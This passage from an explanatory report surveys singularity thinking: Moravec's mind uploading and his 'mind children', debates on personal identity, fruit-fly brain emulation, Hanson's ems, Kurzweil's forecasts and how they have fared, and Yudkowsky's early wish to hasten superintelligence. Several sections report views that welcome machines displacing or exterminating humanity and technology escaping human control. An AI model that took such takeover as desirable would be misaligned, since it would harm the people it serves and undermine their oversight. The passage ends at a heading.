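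The compromise factor is a guess, but at that rate of progress an error of a factor of ten moves the date by less than seven years. The hardware came early. A supercomputer passed ten trillion operations a second in 2000, and graphics cards for home computers did so around 2017. Moravec had also expected cheap general-purpose robots by about 2000, with programs for weeding lawns, cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals, but they did not arrive by then. Even if his estimate of the computing power a mind needs was right, it was little help in predicting when anyone would know how to use that power.

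His case for the takeover depends less on dates. People inherit culture as well as genes, and machines already store and process a growing share of that culture. In passages from the book quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, Moravec wrote that machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human bodies, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Nobody would have to plan this, because whoever builds or buys the robots benefits from each step towards it.

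In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his later book *Robot*, Moravec expected machines to push people out of essential roles, and then they could "displace us from existence" rather quickly. He thought people could retire comfortably for a while by building "tame" superintelligences to look after them. But the future would belong to the wild ones, and people ought to step aside once they had nothing left to contribute. This didn't alarm him, because he saw the machines as humanity's children.

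Moravec's comparison of the machines to children has two weaknesses. Parents die whether or not they have children, but Moravec's machines might cause human extinction. Children also share much of their parents' nature automatically, whereas a machine gets only what its builders or its market put into it, so it could descend from human culture and care about nothing in it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* counts Moravec among those who welcome human extinction, and accuses transhumanists of disguising that extinction by calling posthuman successors "humanity". Moravec did call the robots "ourselves in more potent form", but he also wrote plainly that they would sweep the human race away. Others have since come to want such heirs without sharing his interest in uploading.

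### The surgeon

Moravec did not want merely to watch machines make discoveries. He thought a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain those discoveries in baby-talk. Genetic engineering wouldn't help enough, because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second and protein survives only in a narrow range of conditions. Putting a human brain in a robot body would leave the brain as limited as before. He concluded that the mind had to leave the brain, and he described an operation that might make this possible.

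1. The patient lies awake, with only the skull numbed, next to a computer that has no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain.
2. The hand maps the chemistry of the top few millimetres and records the pulses passing between neurons. From these measurements, and a general understanding of the brain, the surgeon writes a program that models the layer.
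3. The computer runs the model on the same inputs that the living layer receives, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly.
4. The patient gets a button. While they hold it down, electrodes override the layer's signals and send the model's output to the rest of the brain. They should feel no difference.
5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the living layer, which no longer affects anything, and moves on to the next.
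6. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand and the body dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient opens their eyes in a new body.

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec told another version of the story, in which the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so replacing one clump a second would take about 27 years, and a real surgeon would have to work on many clumps at once. Moravec said readers could treat the story as a thought experiment, but he regarded it as a real and highly desirable possibility.

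The patient could now think a thousand times faster. A month would feel like more than eighty years, so they would soon want a larger memory and a higher tolerance for boredom. They could keep backups in case of accidents, travel by laser beam, and send out copies whose memories they later merged with their own. They could also merge memories with other people. Somebody else would always have better skills, and the temptation to replace their own would be overwhelming, so "in the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences."

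Vinge worried that a mind that kept growing would lose touch with the person it started as, and Moravec accepted that this would happen. He expected competition to eventually shape every surviving mind to the same demands, so he thought it made "no ultimate difference" whether machines carried on alone or with uploaded people. By his account, uploading would only delay the individual's disappearance.

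### Whether the patient survives

Many people will say that the patient died on the table and that a program now believes it is the patient. Moravec called this the body-identity view, on which a person lasts only as long as a particular piece of living matter. He instead defended pattern identity, the view that a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body" and the rest is jelly. He compared a person to a sentence, which remains the same sentence however many copies are printed and survives as long as one copy exists.

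Unlike a sentence, a person keeps changing, so if a machine makes two copies of you, they begin to diverge at once. Moravec held that nothing would be lost if one of them were destroyed the instant it arrived, but that destroying one after a year would be murder.

Gradual replacement is the case that most favors this view. Bodies already replace much of their matter, and no single layer of the brain seems to contain the person. But small steps can add up to a large change, just as removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap. Suppose also that a second surgeon collects the discarded cells and rebuilds the original brain in working order. The computer then has the unbroken train of thought, while the rebuilt brain has all the original matter. Thomas Hobbes posed the same puzzle about a ship whose old planks someone saves and reassembles.

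Moravec could not rely much on the slowness of the operation, since he thought scanning the whole brain at once would work just as well. Anyone who would accept the gradual surgery but refuse the scan believes that an unbroken process matters, which is a different view from pattern identity.

Moravec's view runs into trouble when the scan leaves the original person alive. Suppose a woman has her brain scanned, feels nothing and goes home. An hour later the clinic calls to say that her transfer was a success, and asks her to come back so that the staff can dispose of her old body. She will probably refuse. Moravec would tell her that she would lose only an hour of memories, and that she is afraid because humans evolved with only one copy of themselves. He has a point about the hour, since some sedatives stop patients from forming memories for about that long and nobody thinks the patients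 die as a result. But unlike a sedated patient, who wakes up afterwards, the woman expects that someone else will wake up instead of her.

The two sides disagree about whether the copy would be "somebody else", but the case does rule out the simplest version of pattern identity. Moravec agreed that the woman and her copy eventually become two people. They can't both be identical to the woman who walked into the clinic, because then they would be identical to each other.

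The philosopher Derek Parfit avoided this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by denying that identity is what matters. In his example, surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different body, and both patients wake with your memories and character. You can't be both of them, and nothing makes you one rather than the other, so you seem to have ceased to exist. Yet if only one transplant had worked, you would have survived. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure. He concluded that we should care about psychological connection, meaning the links of memory, intention and character between a person now and someone later. A person can have these links to more than one later person, and the links can be stronger or weaker.

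Parfit's view mostly supports Moravec, because it implies that the patient's copy has what matters in survival even if it isn't her. But the view counts against the life Moravec promised after the transfer, because a mind that keeps replacing its memories with better ones gradually loses its links to the patient. Parfit also thought that ordinary survival is a less deep fact than people suppose, and so less good than it seems, which is part of the reason a copy is about as good.

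*The Self and the Future* (1970), by Bernard Williams, had already given a reason to doubt that a person would survive such a transfer. Williams imagines a person who is told that they will be tortured tomorrow, but that their memories will first be replaced with someone else's. Most people would still be afraid, which suggests that they care about what happens to their body whatever memories it holds. But Williams noticed that most people reach the opposite conclusion when the same events are described as two people swapping bodies, so these intuitions are poor evidence for either side.

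### Whether anyone is there

All this assumes that the program in the computer has experiences. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to produce a mind. The analogy doesn't settle the matter, because a simulated calculator really does add, and the dispute is over whether consciousness is more like addition or rain in this respect.

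Moravec's button can't show whether the patient's experience survives the transfer. The patient reports how they feel by speaking or moving, and signals from the brain cause both. If the model sends exactly the signals that the living brain tissue would have sent, the patient will say "no difference" whether or not any experience has been lost.

Chalmers based an argument on the operation in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Suppose that surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and that the final system has no experience. Your experience either vanished all at once, with the replacement of a single neuron, or faded. If it faded, then halfway through you had only a dim experience of a bright red sunset while sincerely insisting that it was vivid. You would be fully rational but completely mistaken about your own experience. Chalmers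 found both outcomes so implausible that he concluded experience would remain.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined a different outcome of the operation, in which the patient goes blind and tries to say so but hears their own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers's argument counts against this outcome, because the remaining neurons fire exactly as before and nothing in the brain has changed that could produce the patient's new, horrified thoughts. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch have defended, is a more serious challenge. On that theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system act on one another, so an ordinary computer has almost none, whatever program it runs. Anyone who accepts the theory also has to accept the odd consequences that Chalmers described.

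Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only replacements that preserve the brain's detailed organisation. Moravec wanted to go further. He had the surgeon merge several clumps into one more efficient program, and he thought mathematicians could rewrite the whole program beyond recognition without harming the person in it. He even wondered whether a person's future experiences might already be implicit in a static description of that person, with no computer running. If a pattern doesn't need to be run, there seems to be little reason to build the computer, which suggests that Moravec's idea of a "pattern" is too broad.

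### From the fly to the human brain

Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host congratulated his guests on being the last generation that needed to reproduce biologically. He said people could now upload their consciousness instead. The most advanced project to claim anything like an upload involves a fruit fly.

A brain emulation is a model meant to match a brain's parts and how they affect one another, at a chosen level of detail. It usually starts from a connectome, or wiring diagram. To map a fly's brain, scientists cut it into thousands of very thin slices, photographed each slice with an electron microscope and traced the wiring from one to the next. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), the map published in 2024 contains 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

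Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model, also in 2024. Each model neuron has a voltage V that follows an equation of the form

τ·dV/dt = −V + I

Here I is the input from other neurons and τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When V passes a threshold, the neuron fires, resets and sends a pulse to its neighbours. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* puts the model's accuracy in predicting motor behaviour at 95%, although the study was about feeding and grooming, a small part of what a fly does.

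In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected this kind of model to a simulated fly body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, contact with food or dust on the antennae is converted into current in particular sensory neurons, activity spreads through the network, and a few output neurons control the body. Two of them steer, one sets the forward speed and another extends the mouthparts. The fly walks, grooms and feeds, but the emulated brain supplies only commands such as "turn", and other software coordinates the legs. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted at the time that Eon had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new part.

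Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulation faithfully copies a brain. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, reports that he and three colleagues connected a roundworm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulation walked very much like a fly, but worms have no legs, so the realism must have come from the training and the body model. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" and found a similar problem in the demonstrations that followed the release of a second fly connectome this year. A virtual fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had memorized one track and made little use of what it saw.

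The work on mice is more careful but covers less of the animal. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly half a billion connections. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded around 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the cells' activity with their wiring. They also built a model that predicts the cells' responses to new videos, but it is an artificial network trained on the recordings, not a simulation of the wiring.

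| Nervous system | Neurons | How many times more a human brain has |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 285 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | about 84,000 | 1 million |
| Fruit-fly brain | about 140,000 | 610,000 |
| Fruit-fly brain and nerve cord (male) | over 166,000 | 520,000 |
| Whole mouse brain | about 70 million | 1,200 |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | 1 |

Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging one would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Checking the traced wiring by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. If that cost rose in proportion to the number of neurons, checking a human brain would cost $9–26 trillion, so nobody will map one until software does nearly all of the checking.

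On its own, even a perfect wiring diagram shows where neurons connect but not how strongly, and the fly modellers had to use AI to infer which connections excite and which inhibit. The diagram also omits the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and the brain's electrical state at any moment. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but sceptics point out that nobody has yet built a convincing digital worm from it.

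The most important omission for uploading is how connections change with experience. An uploaded person whose connections never changed would wake with all their old memories but never form another lasting one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. They see data as the main obstacle, ahead of computing power, because they know of no animal whose entire brain has been recorded neuron by neuron. They think faithful models of brains with under a million neurons could be possible within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that simulating a human brain is a few decades away.

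People who can't wait that long could have their brains preserved. In one method, technicians pump a chemical fixative through the blood vessels to lock the brain's structure in place, then store the brain at a very low temperature. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for preserving the fine wiring of a pig's brain this way. The fixative would kill anyone who was still alive, and nobody expects the tissue to work again, so the plan relies entirely on a later scan. It can succeed only if the fixed structure preserves what the wiring diagram leaves out, someone looks after the brain for decades, someone then wants to run it, and Moravec was right about patterns. If each of these four conditions independently had an even chance of being met, the chance of success would be one in sixteen.

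### What uploaded people would earn

Hanson, who had pressed Vinge on growth rates in 1998, spent years working out what would happen if minds could be transferred to machines. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), he assumes that companies can cheaply scan brains and run them as emulations, or "ems", before anyone builds other machines of human ability. An em remembers being human and can do the job its original did. A company needs to train only one em, which it can then copy to work in a million places at once.

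Copying pushes an em's wage down toward the cost of the hardware that runs her. If an em engineer earns $100 an hour and her hardware costs $1, a copy who accepts $90 still clears $89, and another copy can undercut that one at $80. Hanson estimates that once companies have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the hardware cost. This applies to skilled workers too, because the best engineer is as easy to copy as the worst.

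The argument depends on two conditions, which Hanson states in a passage quoted in Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Enough ems must be willing to copy themselves, and they must not organise to keep wages up. A worldwide limit on copying could keep the first condition from being met, but Hanson thinks enforcing the limit would take intense surveillance, since a single defector with spare hardware could supply a whole workforce.

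Most uploaded people would not even get the low wage. Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive originals, about one person in eight million, to supply most of the workers. Anyone else who uploaded might find that employers preferred another copy of somebody better. Biological humans would have to retire at once. In an interview with MIT IDE, Hanson said that humans would collectively be rich and quickly get richer, but this would not apply to people who own nothing, and he advised everyone to have assets or insurance before ems arrive.

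Most ems who found work would be short-lived copies, made to do a task of an hour or so and then deleted. Hanson expects them to regard deletion as losing a memory rather than as dying, much as Moravec's pattern view of identity would suggest. Competition would favour ems who thought this way, because those who feared deletion would be harder to employ. The pattern view could therefore prevail among ems whether or not it is true.

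The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that Hanson assumes ems are as human as anybody and gives biological people about 2% of the book. If ems have no experiences, the retired humans are the only people in Hanson's scenario whose welfare is at stake. The argument about wages would still hold, since employers pay for work whether or not the worker experiences anything.

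Events since 2016 have made another of Hanson's assumptions less plausible. He supposed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability, which would leave a long period of strong demand for em labour. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, while researchers have only partially emulated a fly. If superhuman machines come first, they might invent uploading, as Good hoped. But the newly uploaded would then compete with machines that don't have to reproduce a human brain to think. Wages would fall towards the cost of the cheapest machine that could do the job, which might be less than the cost of running an em. An upload would then have to live on savings, as a retired human would. It could make them last longer by running slowly, because the cost of running an em falls with its speed. At a thousandth of human speed, it would cost about a thousandth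 as much to run and would experience less than nine hours in a year.

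## Ray Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with AI by 2045

Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI, so that any improvement in AI also makes people more intelligent, whereas Hanson's uploads have to compete with machines for work. Kurzweil, who is 78 and works at Google, invented a scanner that reads aloud to blind people and a synthesiser that sounds like a grand piano. He has forecast since 1999 that computers will match human intelligence by 2029, and since 2005 that the singularity will come in 2045.

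### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology evolves as life does, and that evolution speeds itself up. Engineers use each generation of computers to design a better one. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the work further.

Kurzweil described the growth of any single method of building computers as an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises fast and then flattens as the method reaches its limit. He thought the approaching limit pushes engineers to find another method, which starts a new S-curve. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted how much calculation $1,000 bought on 49 machines, and the time it took for that amount to double fell from three years (1910–1950) to two (1950–1966) and then to about one. He expected Moore's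 law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

This is a reasonable answer to the objection that every exponential trend ends, but it relies on four successful transitions from one technology to the next in a single industry. Aircraft went through similar transitions, from propellers to jets to Concorde, but airliners today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his best-known book, puts the law into equations. If V is the power of computers and W is our knowledge of how to build them, then

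V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

In Kurzweil's model, more knowledge gives better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster. If W is knowledge, then dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth, the φ = 1 case of the growth equation discussed under Vinge. To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil also assumed that spending on computers grows exponentially. The curve then becomes extremely steep but still has a finite value on every date. Kurzweil accepts this and calls "singularity" a metaphor. Because his equations don't determine a date, he had to choose a point on the curve.

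### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2020. He expected the software to take the rest of the decade and to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, so he thought scientists would have good models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Engineers could then copy the brain's methods and reach human-level AI by 2029.

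Kurzweil's argument for the later date has more steps. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs them roughly as follows.

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second.
2. By the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new computers will then match all human brains.
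3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, and each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today.

Kurzweil placed the singularity at the third step because he thought the second would not change human abilities profoundly enough. AI Impacts could not see why the disruption would come only once machines are a billion times ahead. An exponential curve has no special point where it bends, so its shape does not explain the delay either.

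A billionfold increase takes thirty doublings. To fit them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, the price of computing would have to halve about every six months. It has been falling more slowly than that. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, which works out to one doubling every 16 months. Yearly doubling would have multiplied it by about 260,000. Even so, he said in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that cloud computing "gets twice as fast every year for the same money".

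Over forty years, small differences in the doubling time lead to enormous differences in how much computing a dollar buys. The last column below starts from the latest figure Kurzweil gave in that interview, 135 billion calculations a second per dollar, taken here as the value for 2023.

| Doubling time | Growth over 40 years | When $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 1 trillion | 2062 |
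| 16 months | about 1 billion | 2076 |
| 2 years | about 1 million | 2102 |

At the 16-month pace, the second step would arrive around 2036, only a few years late, but the third would be three decades late. Spending ten times as much would bring the date forward by less than five years.

The estimate of the brain's computing power is just as uncertain. In the same interview, Kurzweil said that matching a person takes about a trillion calculations a second, ten thousand times fewer than he had written in 2005. He may have misspoken. If he meant it, enough hardware for one human mind cost about $7 in 2023, and the table's date of 2076 moves up to 2058. His date for human-level AI has stayed at 2029, so it can't depend much on his estimate of the brain's computing power.

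### The merger

The two books also differ about what will happen in 2045. In 2005, Kurzweil called an intimate merger of people with their technology "just the precursor" to the singularity, which would come when machines redesigned themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow. In the 2024 book, he uses "singularity" for the merger itself, in which people add millions of times the computing power of their own brains.

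This is a much easier target than a billion times all human intelligence. If computing per dollar doubled every 16 months, the computing power of a million brains, by the 2005 estimate, would cost about $800,000 in 2045. A rich person could buy that much, but would also need a way to think with it.

Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI through nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell. RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) describes his timetable, in which these robots enter the brain through its capillaries in the early 2030s and connect the cortex to computers in the cloud. When you wanted to know something, the answer would appear in your mind as if you had remembered it. He thinks people who find this repellent will change their minds, as they did about carrying phones.

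The brain may not have room for the nanobots in Kurzweil's plan. A red blood cell is seven or eight thousandths of a millimetre across, and the gaps between brain cells are more than a hundred times narrower. A robot the size of a red blood cell could travel through the capillaries but couldn't leave them to reach individual connections between neurons without pushing tissue aside. It would have to read and influence neurons through the vessel wall, and nobody has built a nanobot that can do this in a human brain. Existing electrodes and other implants connect to far fewer cells than the plan requires.

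If the robots work, the machine part of a person's mind keeps doubling while the biological part stays the same size. If the two are equal in 2035 and the machine part doubles every year, the biological part makes up about 0.1% of the mind by 2045. Kurzweil expects this, and RIA Novosti quotes him as saying that destroying the biological brain would not end the person, since the digital part could go on copying itself. People would then exist only in machine form, so his merger leads to the absorption described in the first section.

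Kurzweil denies that merging with AI would make anyone obsolete. In 2005, he defined humans as "the species that seeks—and succeeds—in going beyond our limitations", so in his view people who outgrow their biology become more human. He repeated the idea in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), where he said that humans had built language and purpose into machines and thereby expanded who they are. Fortune also notes that he advises Subsense, a company working on brain–computer interfaces.

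The definition is too broad, because it also fits Moravec's robots, the heirs of human culture that he expected to replace people. If even a future without people counts as human, the definition can't reassure someone who wants to know whether they will be around to enjoy that future.

A more useful reply would be that each person's mind continues through the merger. The philosopher Susan Schneider disputes this in the same Fortune article, arguing that after too many changes the result may be a different person, and that people could unknowingly end their lives by enhancing themselves. On Parfit's view, the loss would be gradual, with no particular moment of death.

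*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces Kurzweil's interest in the idea to his father's death from a heart attack at 57, and quotes his description of a person as "a mind file" with no backup. He is certain that his father will return. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, he also expects that, by the end of this decade, the messages, photographs and videos people leave behind will be enough to simulate particular people. Such a simulation would much less plausibly be the same person than Moravec's layer-by-layer copy, because two quite different brains could have written the same letters.

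People who decline to merge would do less well. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that superhuman minds would seem to them like "transcendent servants" who needed only a trivial part of their intelligence to satisfy human needs. He also wrote that technology would get out of unenhanced people's control and end their illusion that they could switch it off. In this report's terms, unenhanced people would be redundant and have lost their influence, but they would be comfortable as long as the servants remained willing.

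Kurzweil doesn't expect most people to be left in this position, because information technology gets cheaper quickly. In 2005, he thought a new device took about a decade to go from a luxury to something almost everyone could afford, and that this delay would shrink to two or three years by 2025. But if the power of an enhancement doubles every year, someone three years behind has an eighth of the latest capacity. If intelligence brings money and influence, the people who merge first could decide whether anyone else catches up.

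### Paul Allen's complexity brake

Kurzweil's plan for 2029 relied on understanding the brain, but in 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that this would take much longer. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that human-level software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. They considered the first unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration in neuroscience, because of what they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the brain gets harder to understand as we learn more, since every closer look reveals more variation among neurons.

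Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen claimed, because the genome that guides its growth holds only about 50 million bytes once its repetitions are compressed, and the cortex repeats similar circuits many times. He accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", which means being so absorbed in today's difficulties that one overlooks exponential progress in the tools. He has often cited the Human Genome Project as a precedent, since it finished slightly early after critics had said it would take thousands of years at its original speed.

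The genome's small size is weak evidence that we will soon understand the brain. The rules of Go fit on a page, and people are still learning to play it well after more than two thousand years. The genome also leaves out everything a brain learns. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that data about the brain may accumulate exponentially while insight grows only at a steady rate. Faster machines were enough to sequence the genome because sequencing repeats one measurement three billion times, but nobody knows how to turn understanding into a task like that.

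Each side has been partly right so far. Scientists had no working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and they have only partly emulated even a fly. But AI companies went ahead without such models by training large neural networks on text. Allen's brake turned out not to apply to that approach, so Kurzweil's critics can't use it to defend their position if human-level AI arrives when he predicted.

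The brake does apply to the merger. A company can train a chatbot without knowing how a cortex represents the word "apple", but it can't put the thought of an apple into someone's head without that knowledge, unless a machine learns the brain's code for us. People could therefore spend years alongside superior machines before they could merge with them. Kurzweil's own timetable has such a gap, from 2029 to the early 2030s. If the gap lasted until 2076, most adults alive today would be redundant for the rest of their lives, because they would die before they could merge.

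### How his forecasts have done

Kurzweil says 86% of his forecasts come true. The figure comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), in which he judged 115 of 147 of his own predictions entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct.

Independent graders have given him lower marks. Volunteers who assessed the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* found roughly as many wrong as right. *Assessing Kurzweil* discusses why the scores differ so much. Kurzweil and Stuart Armstrong, the researcher who ran the assessment, split the text into predictions differently. Graders also had to decide whether a sentence like "phones are wireless" meant all phones, most of them or some. A forecast with three of its four parts right might count as mostly true or as false.

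Armstrong later organised a second assessment, of 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. Thirty-four volunteers graded the statements on a five-point scale from true to false, and 24 of them graded every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

The graders all agreed on five statements and marked them all false. These concerned virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that the caller might seem to be in the room. Kurzweil's most accurate predictions were that an underclass would still exist, and that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded their every move.

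The graders were volunteers rather than a random sample, and they often disagreed. A forecast that comes true a year late also counts as false. Two of Kurzweil's forecasts, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, came true in 2020 because of the pandemic. The 86% and the 24% refer to different predictions, so the second figure doesn't refute the first. But his forecasts for twenty years ahead did much worse than those for ten, and in 2005 he put the singularity forty years away.

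His forecasts about computing have mostly been more accurate than this average. He expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2010, and one did in 2011. His forecast for the price of computing was worse. In 2023, $1,000 bought about one-seventieth of the computing power he had forecast for 2020. If that amount doubles every 16 months, it will not reach his 2020 figure until about 2031.

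Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI also looks far more plausible than it did in 1999, when, as he recalls, experts at a Stanford conference expected it to take a hundred years. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor sets a harder test, with two-hour interviews. Kurzweil may well win, although the machines will have been built by a different method from the one he described.

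Kurzweil's 2005 forecasts for medicine, however, have not come true. He expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when doctors would overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. He then expected nanobots to begin reversing ageing in the 2020s. In 2024, he told Science Friday that people would reach "longevity escape velocity" between 2029 and 2035, when each year that passes would add at least a year to the time a person can expect to live. In March 2026, RIA Novosti quoted him as promising to solve ageing within five to ten years. In June, *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reported a similar estimate of about a decade.

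Kurzweil says that medical progress already gives back about four months of life for every year that passes. At that rate, life expectancy in the United States would have risen by three years between 2010 and 2019, but it rose only from 78.7 to 78.8 years. Life expectancy at birth is a crude measure, and drug overdoses held it down, but the figures do not suggest that longevity escape velocity is near.

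One of Kurzweil's favourite examples shows why medicine advances more slowly than computing. He told Science Friday that Moderna used AI and simulated trials to find its Covid vaccine in two days. The company did settle on a design that quickly, in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until that December, after a trial in about 30,000 people. Computers had sped up the design, but the trial still had to wait for enough people to catch the virus. Nanobots in the brain would need trials too, and the volunteers would face much greater risks.

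### Looking for the singularity in economic data

If computing is already speeding up progress in general, economic statistics ought to show it. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, tested this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He defined the singularity as a point after which economic growth accelerates sharply because of computing and AI.

The outcome of his model depends on how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs, above all human labour. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, cheaper computers take a growing share of the economy and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, the work that only people can do limits growth, and most income goes to the people who do it.

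Suppose that capital starts with a third of all income and becomes a million times more productive, while the supply of labour stays the same. In a standard model of this kind, capital's share rises to about 89% if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, but falls below 2% if it is 0.8. The same technical progress could therefore leave workers with about 11% of all income or with more than 98%.

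Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, including that productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches and that capital's share of income should climb towards 100%. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, reports that the data contradicted four of the six, including the one about productivity growth, which was slowing. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nordhaus concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

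This counts against Kurzweil's broader claim that technical progress as a whole is accelerating. By his own figures, computing became thousands of times cheaper while productivity growth slowed, so much more computing must be producing little extra output. This is weaker evidence against his forecast for 2045. An industry that doubles every year from 0.1% of the economy takes about seven years to reach 13%, and three more to equal the whole of today's economy. National statistics might barely register it until it was nearly there. The final version, which Nordhaus published in 2021, also came out before chatbots spread through offices, so its data can't show whether AI has since become a better substitute for office workers.

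## The Singularity Institute, which set out to hasten the singularity and came to oppose the race to it

Kurzweil expected the singularity to arrive roughly on schedule. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought people had a duty to hasten it, and in 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for that purpose. The institute still exists under another name and now asks governments to forbid the work its founders planned to do.

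### A duty to hurry

Yudkowsky was a teenager when he wrote *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a set of guesses about life after the singularity. He considered his next project, *The Plan to Singularity*, the first attempt to sketch a complete path to that future, and he intended to spend his life making it real.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) gave "singularitarian" its active sense. The word had previously meant only someone who believed in the singularity. Under the new definition, singularitarians also had to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. This excluded anyone who hoped to be the first upload and leave everybody else behind, but it could include someone who expected the singularity to kill all humans, themselves included.

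Yudkowsky believed that humanity's best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". He thought no safeguard would hold for a thousand years, so somebody would eventually build a superintelligence, and somebody would also build a weapon that could kill everyone, probably using nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). People could choose only which came first, and he preferred the superintelligence because, unlike a weapon, it could have a conscience. Delay would not change that choice, and 150,000 people were dying every day. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live to see the singularity.

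He opposed regulation for similar reasons. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a short worldwide war, yet he spoke out against banning it, because a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. He also thought a law against nanotechnology would make a law against AI more likely. He compared suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.

The case for speed depends heavily on the remark about conscience. If a superintelligence could itself kill everyone, developing it before the weapon is no improvement. Yudkowsky considered a "Shiva-Singularity", in which any superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity. He thought people might still share it as a goal, since dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. At twenty, then, he was prepared to accept humanity's replacement, as some accelerationists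 are today.

### Why he changed his mind

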